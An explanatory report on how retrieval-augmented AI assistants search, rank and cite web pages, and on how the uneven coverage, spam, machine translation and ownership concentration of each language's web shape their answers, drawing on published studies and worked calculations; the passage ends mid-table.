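# How the structure of each language's web shapes what retrieval-augmented AI models say is true

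## How does a model that searches the web arrive at an answer?

A retrieval-augmented model is a language model that fetches documents, usually web pages, and writes its answer from them. ChatGPT with search, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews all work this way. An answer based on the fetched pages is called grounded, and it usually links to some of them. An assistant gives the reader finished prose instead of the ranked list of pages that an ordinary search engine returns. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) points out that this makes people less likely to click a link, or even to see which sites informed the reply.

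"Belief" here is shorthand for what such a system asserts when asked a question, and doesn't imply that the system has a mind. The same system can hold one belief in English and a different one in Hindi, for example about the date of an election. A belief also belongs to the whole product. Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) write in *Sources of Truth* that people use products rather than models. Other software around the model searches for, selects and cites sources, so two products with the same model can give different answers.

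Suppose a woman in Houston asks a model, in Spanish, how to register to vote. The correct answer is that she sends an application to her county's voter registrar at least thirty days before the election. The model goes through several steps to reach an answer, and at each one either the Spanish-language web or the model itself can introduce an error.

### Writing the query

The woman's own words may never reach a search engine. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, reviews the results and may then send more specific ones. In Google's version, called "query fan-out", the model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time.

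The language of each of those queries largely determines which pages the search can return. The choice makes only a modest difference for Spanish in Texas, because the state publishes election guidance in both Spanish and English. It matters more for her neighbour who asks in Nepali. A Nepali query about voter registration will mostly match pages about elections in Nepal, so the model would do better to search in English and translate what it finds. For a question about a local election in Nepal, it would do better to search in Nepali. *MARS* (2026), a project that trains search agents on Wikipedia in several languages, instructs the model to treat the question's language as a starting point, but lets it choose another language that may cover the matter better.

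Models may work in English even when the user writes in another language. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Often Switches To English In Fan-Out Queries* reports data from the analytics firm Peec AI in which ChatGPT ran background queries in English for people who had written in other languages. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) translate the task into English, plan in English and then answer.

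A model's training also influences which search terms it uses. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) replayed commercial questions through the engines' developer interfaces, which showed ChatGPT adding brands it had learned about in training to its searches. The same presumably happens with public bodies. A model that has learned which office runs elections in Texas can search for that office by name, but if it has learned little about elections in Senegal, it must search in general terms and rely on whatever the search returns.

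### Language, country and locale

A question in Spanish could concern any of several countries, each with its own rules. A Mexican citizen applies for a voting card from the Instituto Nacional Electoral. Argentina builds its electoral roll from the state's identity records, so an Argentine has nothing to apply for. Spain's roll comes from the municipal registers of residents and is kept by an office inside the Instituto Nacional de Estadística. The Mexican and Spanish institutes both go by the initials INE, so a short query containing "INE" and "votar" could return pages about either country. The Spanish-language web is therefore made up of many national webs, each with its own ministries, newspapers and advice sites. Most pages in Japanese, by contrast, are written for readers in Japan, so a model that gets the language right has usually got the country right too.

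A locale is a language together with a place, such as Spanish in Texas or French in Senegal. Search engines have a similar notion, which Bing calls the "market" and writes as a language plus a country or region, such as en-US. *Grounding agents with Bing Search tools*, Microsoft's guide for developers who connect models to Bing, encourages them to set the market whenever they know it. If they choose one that Bing does not list, Bing substitutes the market that its internal mapping treats as the best fit.

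An older Microsoft list of these markets, for a search interface the company has since retired, has five entries for Spanish (Argentina, Chile, Mexico, Spain and the United States) and one for Japanese. India and Indonesia appear with English only. The French entries are Belgium, Canada, France and Switzerland, so someone asking in French from Dakar had no market for Senegal, and the only French-language substitutes were in Europe or Canada. Bing's present coverage may well be wider.

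The user's location is a separate input from the language of the question. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT estimates a general location from the user's internet address and may share it with search providers or add the city to the query. A VPN can make this estimate wrong because it routes traffic through another place. Software that calls a model directly may supply no location. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a developer reports that the search tool then defaulted to the United States. This is one person's report about one model, but it should worry anyone who tests other languages by script, because a French question sent with an American location doesn't simulate a Senegalese user well. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026), a study of commercial recommendations, treats the question's language and the apparent internet address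 as separate factors.

Web addresses are also an unreliable guide to locale. MedlinePlus, a US government health site, has a Spanish section whose pages are local and official for the woman in Houston but foreign to a reader in Bogotá. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recorded both whether each citation was on a national domain such as .jp and whether its address suggested that the page was in the user's language.

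### What the index holds

A search engine answers queries from an index of pages it has already collected. It collects them with crawlers, programs that follow links and download what they find. Some assistants can also open live pages, though OpenAI lets developers turn this off and limit the model to indexed or cached results. The evidence pool is the set of documents that a search could return for a question in a given language, and a page outside it cannot be a source for the answer, however good the page is.

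Pages are often missing because nobody has written them in that language. Others exist only as scanned notices, which are hard to find by their text, or sit inside apps or behind a login. Site owners can also block crawlers, usually with a small file called robots.txt. To be eligible for ChatGPT's search results, a site must allow a crawler named OAI-SearchBot, and OpenAI says the site's host must also let that crawler's traffic through. An election office whose network blocks automated visitors could therefore be missing from the pool without anyone there choosing to exclude it.

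Google's AI features can use a page only if it is in Google's index and eligible to appear in ordinary search results with a text snippet. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a test of a further control, which lets owners withdraw a site from the AI features while keeping it in ordinary search. If the careful publishers in a language withdraw and the careless ones stay, the pages available to the AI features in that language become less reliable overall, even if nobody writes anything new.

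Several assistants may use the same search index, so a gap in that index can affect users of more than one product. Microsoft says its Web IQ search service powers both Copilot and ChatGPT, and cautions that coverage varies by language and market.

The pool for the Houston question will contain pages of very different quality. An official source is a page from the body responsible for the matter, here the Texas Secretary of State's page on registration. An aggregator is a site that mainly republishes, summarises or collects what others have written, such as one with a table of registration deadlines for all fifty states, copied from official sites. Such a table can be more convenient than the originals and stay correct for years, but it becomes wrong if a state changes its deadline and nobody updates the table.

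Spam consists of pages that people or machines make in bulk to win search traffic or advertising money. An example is ten thousand pages with the same text, each titled "How to register to vote in" followed by the name of a different town. Google prohibits making separate pages for every variation of a search when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers, and runs systems to block spam. Such a rule helps users only as far as the systems enforcing it can recognise spam in the users' language.

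A data void is a topic with so little reliable material that whoever publishes on it dominates the results. Suppose a rumour spreads, a week before the election, that naturalised citizens must register again. Newspapers and officials deny it in English and Spanish within a day, but nobody denies it in Nepali. The only Nepali page on the subject is a blog post that repeats the rumour, so it is the best match for a Nepali query. Better ranking of Nepali pages cannot help, because there is no other page to rank. A model that also searches in English may find the denials, so switching to English is not always a fault.

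### Ranking the pages

A ranker sorts the candidate pages, and the order matters because the model receives only part of the list. Microsoft's developer tool returns five results by default and fifty at most. Google says its AI features rely on the same core ranking systems as the rest of Google Search, which rank pages by quality as well as relevance. OpenAI discloses less about ChatGPT's ranking but says it uses multiple factors.

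Modern rankers compare meaning as well as words. Software turns the query and each page into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Chen and Koudas, who worked with English questions about American markets, describe ChatGPT's search as ordering pages more by similarity in meaning than by shared keywords. The technique can match a Spanish question to an English page if the software learned both languages well. Its comparisons are likely to be less accurate in languages it learned little of, such as many smaller ones.

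How people write and link affects which pages rank highly. An election office may title its page with the legal name of a procedure, while an aggregator phrases the question as people ask it and so matches their searches better. Links from other sites can raise a page's ranking, which favours webs with many sites that link to one another. When a few sites or owners receive most of the traffic or citations, known as source concentration, the same names can appear at the top for many questions.

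### Reading, reconciling and citing

After receiving search results, a model using OpenAI's search tool can run another search, open a page or look for a passage within one. By default, the tool limits how much text it returns. Models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the same sentence usually takes more tokens in Hindi or Amharic than in English, so the same limit may cover less of a page in those languages. A model trained on little Nepali could also miss a clause that exempts some voters from a deadline. Some models also show a language preference, which means they tend to use documents in one language over equally relevant documents in another.

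The model then has to reconcile the pages. Suppose the official page gives a deadline of thirty days and three other pages give twenty-eight. The agreement among those three would be some evidence for twenty-eight if their authors had each checked independently. But if two of the pages were copied from the third, all three rest on a single report. Its error then looks like a consensus, and a model that picks the most common answer will get the deadline wrong.

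Instructions can help. *CocoonBench* (2026), a test of search agents that work across languages, instructs the agent to prefer primary or authoritative sources and to treat blog posts, forums and AI-generated summaries as leads. When sources disagree, the agent should search again before concluding that the conflict is real. This advice is sound, but it assumes that an authoritative source exists and is in the index.

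Finally, the model writes the answer and cites a few pages. OpenAI gives developers both the list of pages consulted and the list of citations, and says the first is often longer. A reader who checks only the links will not see the other pages the model read. A link also doesn't prove that a sentence came from the linked page, because the model may have drawn on what it learned in training.

### Stored and fetched knowledge

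During training, a language model adjusts a very large set of numbers, its parameters, until it can predict text well. The facts it retains from training are its stored knowledge, which stops at a cutoff date and includes no reliable record of where each fact came from. Fetched knowledge is the text that the search retrieves when a user asks a question. It can be only hours old, and a reader can trace it, but it depends on every step above working.

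A model's stored knowledge and the pages it fetches can come from different sites. OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, for pages that may go into training and another, OAI-SearchBot, for search, and a site can allow either one without the other. A newspaper that wants readers but objects to training may therefore appear among the fetched pages but contribute little to the stored knowledge. The two sources also mix languages differently. A fact that the model learned from English text can appear in a Spanish answer even if the model fetched no English pages, whereas fetched knowledge comes in whatever languages the queries reached.

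A model's stored knowledge can also conflict with the pages it fetches. If Texas shortened its deadline from thirty days to fifteen after the model's cutoff, the model would have stored thirty, the official page would give fifteen, and a neglected aggregator would still give thirty. If the search returned the official page, the model could detect the conflict and might resolve it correctly. If it returned only the aggregator, the page would match the model's stored knowledge, and the woman in Houston would get an outdated answer with a citation.

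In OpenAI's main developer interface, the model can decide whether to search, so it may answer a question that seems settled, such as how to register to vote, using only what it learned in training. Even when it does search, its answer can include information from training. Chen and Koudas, for example, describe answers that name brands none of the cited pages mention.

Researchers can separate the model's influence on an answer from the web's. One way is to switch search off and ask again. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, using questions about news too recent for any of the models to have stored. Researchers can also supply the pages themselves. If faithful translations of the same pages produce a different answer in another language, the cause lies with the model. If the answer changes only when the pages do, the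 web is the more likely cause. Separating the two is much harder when researchers cannot see the pages. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* could not rule out retrieval as the explanation for its finding, because the consumer interface it studied returned no citations.

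## How much of each language's web is spam, machine translation or AI-written text?

About 41% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that a non-profit collects anew roughly every month, are in English. Only 0.65% are in Arabic, which has about 370 million speakers. Search companies keep their indexes private, so researchers often study Common Crawl to estimate what a retrieval system might find in each language. It is an imperfect substitute because it misses sites that block its crawler and includes many pages that no search engine would rank highly.

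*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models command thirty languages, lists each language's share of the March 2026 crawl beside its number of speakers, including second-language speakers. Dividing share by speakers, with English set at 1, gives a rough idea of how many pages each language has per speaker.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of crawled pages (%) | Pages per speaker (English = 1) |
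|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 10 | 1.15 | 4 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | 4 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72 | 1.7 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 1.6 |
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06 | 1 |
| French | 310 | 4.61 | 0.5 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 | 0.3 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 | 0.2 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Nepali | 32 | 0.053 | 0.06 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 0.02 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

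English is unremarkable by this measure, and Icelandic, with fewer than 400,000 speakers, does better. Most of the languages that do badly are widely spoken ones from poorer countries. Tamil has the same share of the crawl as Basque, although it has more than a hundred times as many speakers. Tagalog does badly partly because people in the Philippines publish in English, so a Tagalog speaker may well find the right page, but in English.

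These shares are uncertain. Common Crawl acknowledged in December 2024 that its data had always been biased towards English, and Burkert and colleagues warn that language-identification software probably undercounts some languages that use non-Latin scripts. Other methods give very different figures. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% in August 2026, but it counts whole sites instead of pages. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), which looks at the million most visited sites and allows for sites that publish in several languages, puts English at 22% of pages. Smaller languages also don't always rank in order of how many speakers they have. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that Persian had slightly more pages than Arabic in the July 2026 crawl.

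The same number of bad pages makes up a larger share of a small web than of a large one. An average crawl captures about 2.7 billion pages (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026). About 80,000 of them, or 0.003%, are in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. Publishing 10,000 spam pages in Kinyarwanda would add the equivalent of an eighth of the crawl's pages in that language, while in English it would add about one page for every 100,000. Any prolific publisher can likewise supply a larger share of the pages in a small language. For example, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in one large web collection but only 0.2% of the Chinese pages.

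The amount of spam in each language is harder to estimate because few public measurements of search spam are broken down by language. Researchers have mostly counted AI-written text and machine translation, which are easier to define. Both overlap with spam, but spammers can also hire people to write, and AI-written text can be legitimate, as when a careful health ministry uses a model to draft its vaccination advice.

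### AI-written text

In October 2026, Visokay and colleagues published the most thorough count of AI-written pages so far. They drew 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls made between January 2019 and August 2026, and kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. They counted a page if a language model had written or revised its text, so the total includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot only corrected for grammar, as well as sites generated entirely by AI.

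Software that detects AI text makes mistakes in both directions, and the raw share of flagged pages can mislead badly. Suppose a detector flags a share *F* of all pages. It wrongly flags a share *f* of the human-written ones and catches a share *s* of the AI-written ones. If the true share of AI pages is *p*, then

*F* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*), and so *p* = (*F* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If the detector flags 10% of pages, wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages and catches 73% of AI-written ones, the true share of AI-written pages is about 13%. If it catches only 36% of AI-written pages, the same 10% implies a true share of about 26%. The estimate depends heavily on *s*, the share of AI-written pages the detector catches, which is also the hardest number to find out.

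To estimate the false-alarm rate, *f*, Visokay and colleagues ran their main detector on crawls from before 2022, when very little of the web could have come from a language model, and counted every flag as a false alarm. The detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. To check the assumption that people wrote nearly all of the old pages, the team ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of them, and it flagged two. To estimate *s*, the share of AI text the detector catches, they used text already labelled as human-written or machine-written. The main detector caught about 73% of fully AI-written English text but only 36% of AI text in other languages.

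Their statistical model makes this kind of correction separately for groups of similar pages, adds a second detector for English, and accounts for uncertainty about the error rates in its results. It then weights each group by its size in the crawl. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. The estimate covers all pages online at the time, including old ones, so the share among new pages is presumably higher. Visokay and colleagues cite Dolezal and colleagues, who found that about 35% of English pages newly archived by mid-2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted.

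In August 2026, 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI text, compared with 20.2% of pages that combined English with another language and 17.0% of pages with no English. In February 2023, the share for English-only pages was only 0.6 points higher than for pages with no English. English having more commercial sites or longer pages does not explain the gap, which barely changed when the team compared pages of similar length, domain and link position.

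These results are evidence against the assumption that machine-made text is mainly a problem in languages other than English. They don't show that English is the worst language to search in, however. About a quarter of all the pages in the estimate were in English only and free of AI text, a larger share than all the pages in any other language. An English search can still draw on far more human writing, though that writing is mixed with more machine-made text.

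### How firm is the comparison between languages?

The 17.0% figure is an average over every language except English, so the share in any one language could be much higher or lower. Visokay and colleagues give no separate figures for Spanish, Hindi or Nepali because their labelled collections were too patchy. Their multilingual collection includes Chinese, German, Russian and Italian but not French, Spanish or Japanese, and its machine text came from 2023 models. More than half of the non-English pages are in languages missing from every set the team used to tune the detector.

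The average itself depends on the 36% catch rate. By a rough calculation, the estimated shares of AI text in English and the other languages would be equal if the detector caught about 19% of AI text outside English. A rate that low is conceivable for languages on which nobody has tested the detector, or for text from newer models. The commercial detector caught 71% of the same non-English test texts, though, so AI text in those languages is not inherently hard to recognise. The team also had no labelled examples of AI-edited text outside English. If Germans polish their pages with chatbots as often as Americans do, the detector may have missed more of the German cases.

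English probably does have the higher share, given how wide the gap is, but the gap's exact size is much less certain than the narrow statistical margins suggest. The study doesn't show whether any other individual language's web is cleaner than the English web.

### Where the AI text is

The share of pages with AI text also varies by type of site. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of pages on .com addresses contained AI text, compared with 14.6% on .org, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. The low .gov figure is reassuring for the woman in Houston, whose official sources use American government addresses. It is less informative about Nepal, where government addresses end in .gov.np, because the study sorted pages by only the last part of the address. Nepalese ministries therefore fall into a large "other" group with shops and blogs from all over the world. We don't know whether ministries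 outside the United States have been as slow to adopt AI text.

The team also ranked sites by PageRank, a score that rises when many important sites link to a site. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages from the best-linked sites and 27.5% of pages from the worst-linked. The two lowest-ranked of the six groups, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text since the end of 2021.

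Since links can raise a page's ranking, search results should contain less AI text than a random sample of the web would contain. This protection may be weaker in a language with few well-linked sites.

### Machine translation

Long before chatbots, people filled parts of the web by running articles through translation software. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) uses crawls made between December 2017 and February 2020, so it describes the web before ChatGPT. It merges sentence pairs that other researchers had matched across languages using embeddings into larger groups. If an English sentence matched one in Spanish and another in Portuguese, all three went into the same group. The groups contain 6.4 billion distinct sentences in 90 languages.

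The reason for the grouping is that people rarely pay to have a page translated into ten languages, while software does it for almost nothing, so a sentence that exists in many languages is more likely to be machine-translated. Thompson and colleagues tested this with a program that scores translation quality. Sentences found in only two languages averaged 74.5, and those found in eight or more averaged 68.3. The score fell in all eight translation directions they tried.

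Smaller languages had much more of this material. In the ten languages with the most data, a translated sentence appeared in four languages on average, compared with 8.6 in the ten with the least. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation dominates the translated text in smaller languages and makes up a large fraction of all web text in those languages.

The claim about translated text is better supported than the claim about the whole web. The researchers could calculate what fraction of a language's sentences have a translation for only 54 of the 90 languages, because they lacked total sentence counts for the rest, which were the smallest. The software that matched the sentences is also biased towards machine translations over human ones, so the collection may contain too many of them. And a crawler that follows links from a page to its own translations will find more translated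 pages than a random sample would. Still, these biases are unlikely to explain the basic pattern. The curators of another large translation collection told the researchers that, in smaller languages, removing the output of common translation plug-ins removed most of what they had scraped.

To see what was being translated, the researchers had linguists sort 10,000 English sentences by topic. The linguists put 22.5% of the sentences found in two languages under "conversation and opinion", compared with 40.1% of those found in eight or more. When the researchers searched for a hundred of these widely translated sentences, most came from articles that took little knowledge to write, such as tips for new boat owners or advice on deciding to be happy. The articles appeared to have been written in English, probably to earn advertising money, and translated into many other languages for the same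 reason. This is about as close as the research comes to measuring spam by language.

Copied pages can therefore create a false consensus across languages. A model that searches in English, Hindi and Nepali may find the same mistaken article three times, once in each language.

Thompson and colleagues knew of no newer public collection that would let them repeat their analysis. The count by Visokay and colleagues doesn't replace it, because their correction treats everything from before 2022 as free of AI text, including all the machine translation already online. A Nepali page that a program translated badly in 2019 therefore counts as human-written in their estimate. Their lower figure for languages other than English means less text from language models, but it may not mean less machine-generated text overall.

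Translation software has improved greatly since 2020, but least in the languages whose speakers need it most. Burkert and colleagues, who work for a company that sells translation services, had more than fifty models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and compared the results with the originals. Translation quality correlated closely with a language's share of Common Crawl. The gap between languages is narrowing with each generation of models. For now, a site owner who machine-translates an article into forty languages will probably publish the worst versions in the languages with the fewest other pages that could contradict them.

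### Wikipedias filled by machine

Automation has greatly enlarged a few editions of Wikipedia. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has around six million articles, more than the German or French edition. By that count, Cebuano would be one of the best-documented languages in the world. But Lsjbot, a program Sverker Johansson wrote in Sweden, generated nearly all of the articles from databases of places and species. Such articles can be accurate, but they are mostly short and formulaic, and they give Cebuano speakers very little information about voting or medicine.

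Greenlandic Wikipedia had a worse problem, because contributors who could not speak the language had filled it with machine translations with serious errors. Its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, asked for it to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed in 2025. These are two striking cases, and they may not be typical of the three hundred or so editions.

Errors on Wikipedia can spread further than errors on an ordinary website. Thompson and colleagues note that developers often repeat Wikipedia text several times in training data because they regard it as high quality. If developers do the same with an edition full of machine translations, they will train the model on its mistakes several times. Search assistants also rely on Wikipedia for their answers, at least in English.

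### Do these pages reach answers?

AI assistants appear to use some of the web's machine-made pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They used a script to enter the questions on the ordinary websites, so that they would get what a user gets, and collected 26,266 different cited pages. They could extract text from 73% of these pages, and a commercial detector classed about 16% of that text as AI-generated.

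AI-generated pages made up 27.8% of Copilot's cited sources, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. All four assistants answered the same questions with the same web available to them, so the gap between Copilot and ChatGPT must come from how each product searches for and selects sources. Companies can evidently reduce the problem without waiting for the web to improve.

The true figures are probably higher. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tested the detector on 200 human texts and 200 new AI texts, it classified them all correctly, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. They also left out pages that the detector rated only "possibly AI". The 16% share is still lower than the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages as a whole, which would fit with search engines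 filtering out some of the worst material. But the comparison is loose, because the two studies used different detectors and definitions, and only one corrected for missed pages.

Most of the AI-generated sources came from obscure sites. The 25 most cited sites received 24% of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. Wikipedia was the most cited site, and government sites received 33% of the citations within the top 25. That figure somewhat overstates how much the assistants relied on government information, because about 14 of the 33 percentage points came from PubMed Central, a US government-run archive of journal articles that the researchers counted as a government site. The assistants also cited 28 pages that the detector classed as AI-generated from Factually, a site whose homepage says "Accuracy is hard" and which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool."

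Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the AI-generated pages were wrong or made the answers worse. Some may have accurately summarized good sources. But a reader who sees a list of links may assume that a person researched the matter, when a model may have written the linked page from its own stored knowledge.

Every question in the study was in English and relevant to the United States. The researchers excluded other regions because they did not know those countries' sources well enough to judge them. Repeating the study in Nepali would require that local knowledge and a detector tested on Nepali. Answers to Nepali speakers might contain fewer AI-generated sources if the Nepali web has less AI text, or more if it has too few prominent sites to outrank the obscure ones. ChatGPT also sometimes searches in English for people who write in other languages, so some of the AI text in those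 answers may come from the English web.

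## What happens when a few platforms or owners hold most of a language's web?

Copied pages can make one mistake look like a consensus, and the risk is greater where a few sites or owners supply most of what a model retrieves.

### How researchers measure concentration

Suppose AI assistants in one language cite news sites 100 times in a month, and five sites receive 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 of those citations. The simplest measure of concentration is the top site's share, here 50%, but it doesn't show how the other citations are divided.

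The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, measures how unequal the shares are. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, calculates it from the gaps between every pair of sites. If there are *U* sites, site *i* has *x*ᵢ citations and the average is *x̄*, then

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2 × *U*² × *x̄*).

In the example, the gaps between the ten pairs add up to 200. The double sum counts each pair twice, so *G* = 400 / (2 × 25 × 20) = 0.4. A value of 0 means that every site has the same number of citations, and a value near 1 means that one site out of many has almost all of them.

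The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition regulators use to judge mergers, is the sum of the squared percentage shares. For the five sites here, it is 2,500 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 3,250. A market with a single owner scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of sites, which is the number of equal-sized sites that would produce the same score. For these five sites, it is about 3.1.

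All of these figures get worse if the company that owns the largest site also owns the second largest.

| Measure | Five separate sites | Same sites, grouped under four owners |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 50% | 70% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| HHI | 3,250 | 5,250 |
| Effective number | 3.1 | 1.9 |

The Gini coefficient can mislead on its own. If two sites each receive half the citations, the Gini is 0, even though readers have little choice. A long list of rarely cited sites pushes the Gini up. Yang found this problem in 24,000 conversations with search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, held between March and May 2025. The twenty most cited news outlets supplied 31.9% of the Google models' news citations and 28.5% of Perplexity's, so Google looks more concentrated. But Perplexity had the higher Gini, 0.77 against 0.69, because it cited 1,430 different news outlets,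 many of them only once or twice, while Google cited 881. OpenAI's models were the most concentrated on both measures, and Reuters alone received 22.8% of their news citations.

### Nine pages and one mistake

Imagine a yes-or-no claim, such as that voters must register again after moving house. Each independent source gets it wrong with probability 0.3, and a model reads nine pages and adopts whatever most of them say. With nine independent sources, the model errs only if at least five are wrong:

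P(error) = Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(9−*k*), for *k* from 5 to 9, which is about 0.099.

If a model gives the majority answer from nine independent pages, each wrong 30% of the time, its answer is wrong about 10% of the time. If three independent owners each supply three identical pages, the model is wrong when at least two of the owners are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. If all nine pages copy one source, the probability is 0.3, the same as for a single page, although the user may see nine links in each case.

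The effective number of owners is only a rough guide to this risk. If one owner supplies five identical pages and four independent sites supply one page each, the effective number is 2.8, close to the 3 of the previous case. But the five pages form a majority, so the model is wrong whenever that owner is, which is 30% of the time instead of 21.6%.

The calculation assumes that every source has the same error rate, that separate owners make their mistakes independently, and that sources are right more often than not. If most sources share a popular misconception, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single source. With an error rate of 0.6, nine independent sources mislead the model about 73% of the time, compared with 60% for a single source. Concentration can help when the dominant source is accurate. Nine copies of a page from an election office that errs 5% of the time are a better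 basis for an answer than nine independent blogs that each err 30% of the time.

Real assistants don't usually count votes. They may give an official page more weight, skip duplicates or search again. They also have stored knowledge, which may come from the same widely copied source. Ownership doesn't show exactly who copied whom either, because two newspapers in one group can have separate newsrooms and rival newspapers can print the same agency report. The percentages therefore show the direction of the effect, not how often any product is wrong.

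### Baidu and Google in Chinese

In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared the sources in the AI-written overviews on the two search engines' results pages. They machine-translated 500 English questions that people had typed into Bing into Chinese, and submitted both versions to both engines in June and July 2026.

| Setting | Questions with an overview | Different sites cited | Top site's share | Gini coefficient |
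|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, Chinese | 82.0% | 443 | 27.1% | 0.895 |
| Google, Chinese | 97.6% | 2,843 | 6.6% | 0.500 |
| Google, English | 97.0% | 2,677 | 5.5% | 0.462 |

Baidu's own services dominated its overviews. Among the most cited were its encyclopedia, Baidu Baike; Baijiahao, where outside writers publish articles; and the question-and-answer site Baidu Zhidao. An average Baidu overview had about fifteen links, and roughly four of them went to a single one of the 443 sites. (Li and colleagues describe counting each site at most once per overview, but no site could then have exceeded 6.7% of the total, so the published shares must include repeated links.)

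They also counted each Baidu service as a separate site. Grouping the services under their owner would make Baidu's top share even higher. But Baijiahao has many authors, so four links to it could lead to articles by four people who checked the matter separately. Neither count shows how many independent reports an overview is based on.

The three settings cited very different sites. Li and colleagues divided the number of sites that two settings shared by the number that appeared in either. The result was 3.4% for Google in Chinese and English, 3.2% for Baidu and Google in Chinese, and 0.8% for Baidu in Chinese and Google in English. This measure makes Baidu look more isolated than it was. Baidu cited only 443 sites and Google in Chinese cited 2,843, so the result would have been low even if Google had cited every site that Baidu did. Almost a quarter of Baidu's sites (103) also appeared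 in Google's Chinese overviews.

The answers were nevertheless fairly similar. For the 331 questions that produced an overview in all three settings, Li and colleagues compared embeddings of the texts on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The median similarity was 0.81 between Baidu and Google in Chinese, 0.79 between Google's Chinese and English answers, and 0.70 between Baidu in Chinese and Google in English. The choice of sources may matter little for general-knowledge questions such as what electromagnetic waves are made of, which made up about two-thirds of the sample. However, the comparison is too coarse to detect many factual errors. Two answers that differed only in whether they gave a deadline of thirty or twenty-eight days would score very close to 1. The software also processed only the beginning of long answers.

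The study cannot establish whether the Chinese web is more concentrated than the English one. Separating the effect of the platform from that of the language would require results from each engine in each language, and Baidu produced an overview for only 20 of the 500 English questions. Google's results were about as concentrated in Chinese as in English, which suggests that the difference has more to do with Baidu than with Chinese. We don't know whether Baidu would favour its own services as strongly in English. Google's Chinese results are also an odd stand-in for the Chinese web, because mainland China blocks Google and publishers there have little reason to make their pages easy for it to find.

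The questions were also unusual for Chinese speakers, such as the average salary of a teacher in Texas and the weather in Oregon in May. Questions about schools or hospitals in Chengdu would be a better test of which engine can find local sources. Li and colleagues submitted all the questions from Milan, with an English interface for Google, so a user in Chengdu might get different overviews.

### Who owns the news that models cite

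Ownership is harder to study than websites because no common register records it. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, used Wikipedia and its database, Wikidata, to identify the owners of 9,761 news sites, and combined this data with estimates of each site's traffic. They calculated the HHI for 77 countries in which they could find at least five owners, counting all of a country's state-controlled outlets as one owner.

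In the 42 countries with the best data, the median HHI was 1,715, equivalent to about six equal owners, and the largest owner typically held 29% of the traffic. Grouping sites by owner multiplied the HHI by 1.3 in the median country. The number of owners alone is a poor guide to concentration. The United Kingdom has 215 identified owners and an HHI of 1,877, while Turkey has 26 and an HHI of 1,360. The BBC accounts for 1,600 of the United Kingdom's points because it holds 40% of British news traffic in the data. Whether that concentration makes AI models' answers worse depends mostly on how accurate the BBC is.

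The index seems to capture something real about ownership. In a survey covering 55 countries, journalists reported more pressure from owners where ownership was more concentrated, although the correlation was modest (0.32). A version of the index that counted each site separately, regardless of owner, showed no clear relationship with that pressure.

The figures are least reliable for poorly documented countries, where they would be most useful. Volunteers record fewer of the owners there, and the calculation leaves out sites with no recorded owner, which makes these markets look more concentrated than they are. The figures also measure concentration by country rather than by language. An answer to a question in Spanish could draw on newspapers from twenty countries, so Spanish-language news is much less concentrated than any one national market. But only Honduran outlets are likely to have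 reported on a town council in Honduras.

Carragher and Carley then compared outlets' traffic with how often five AI systems cited them, using citation counts from the marketing company Ahrefs. An HHI ratio above 1 means that a system's citations are more concentrated than people's visits.

| System | Citations ÷ traffic, by outlet | Citations ÷ traffic, by owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
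| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
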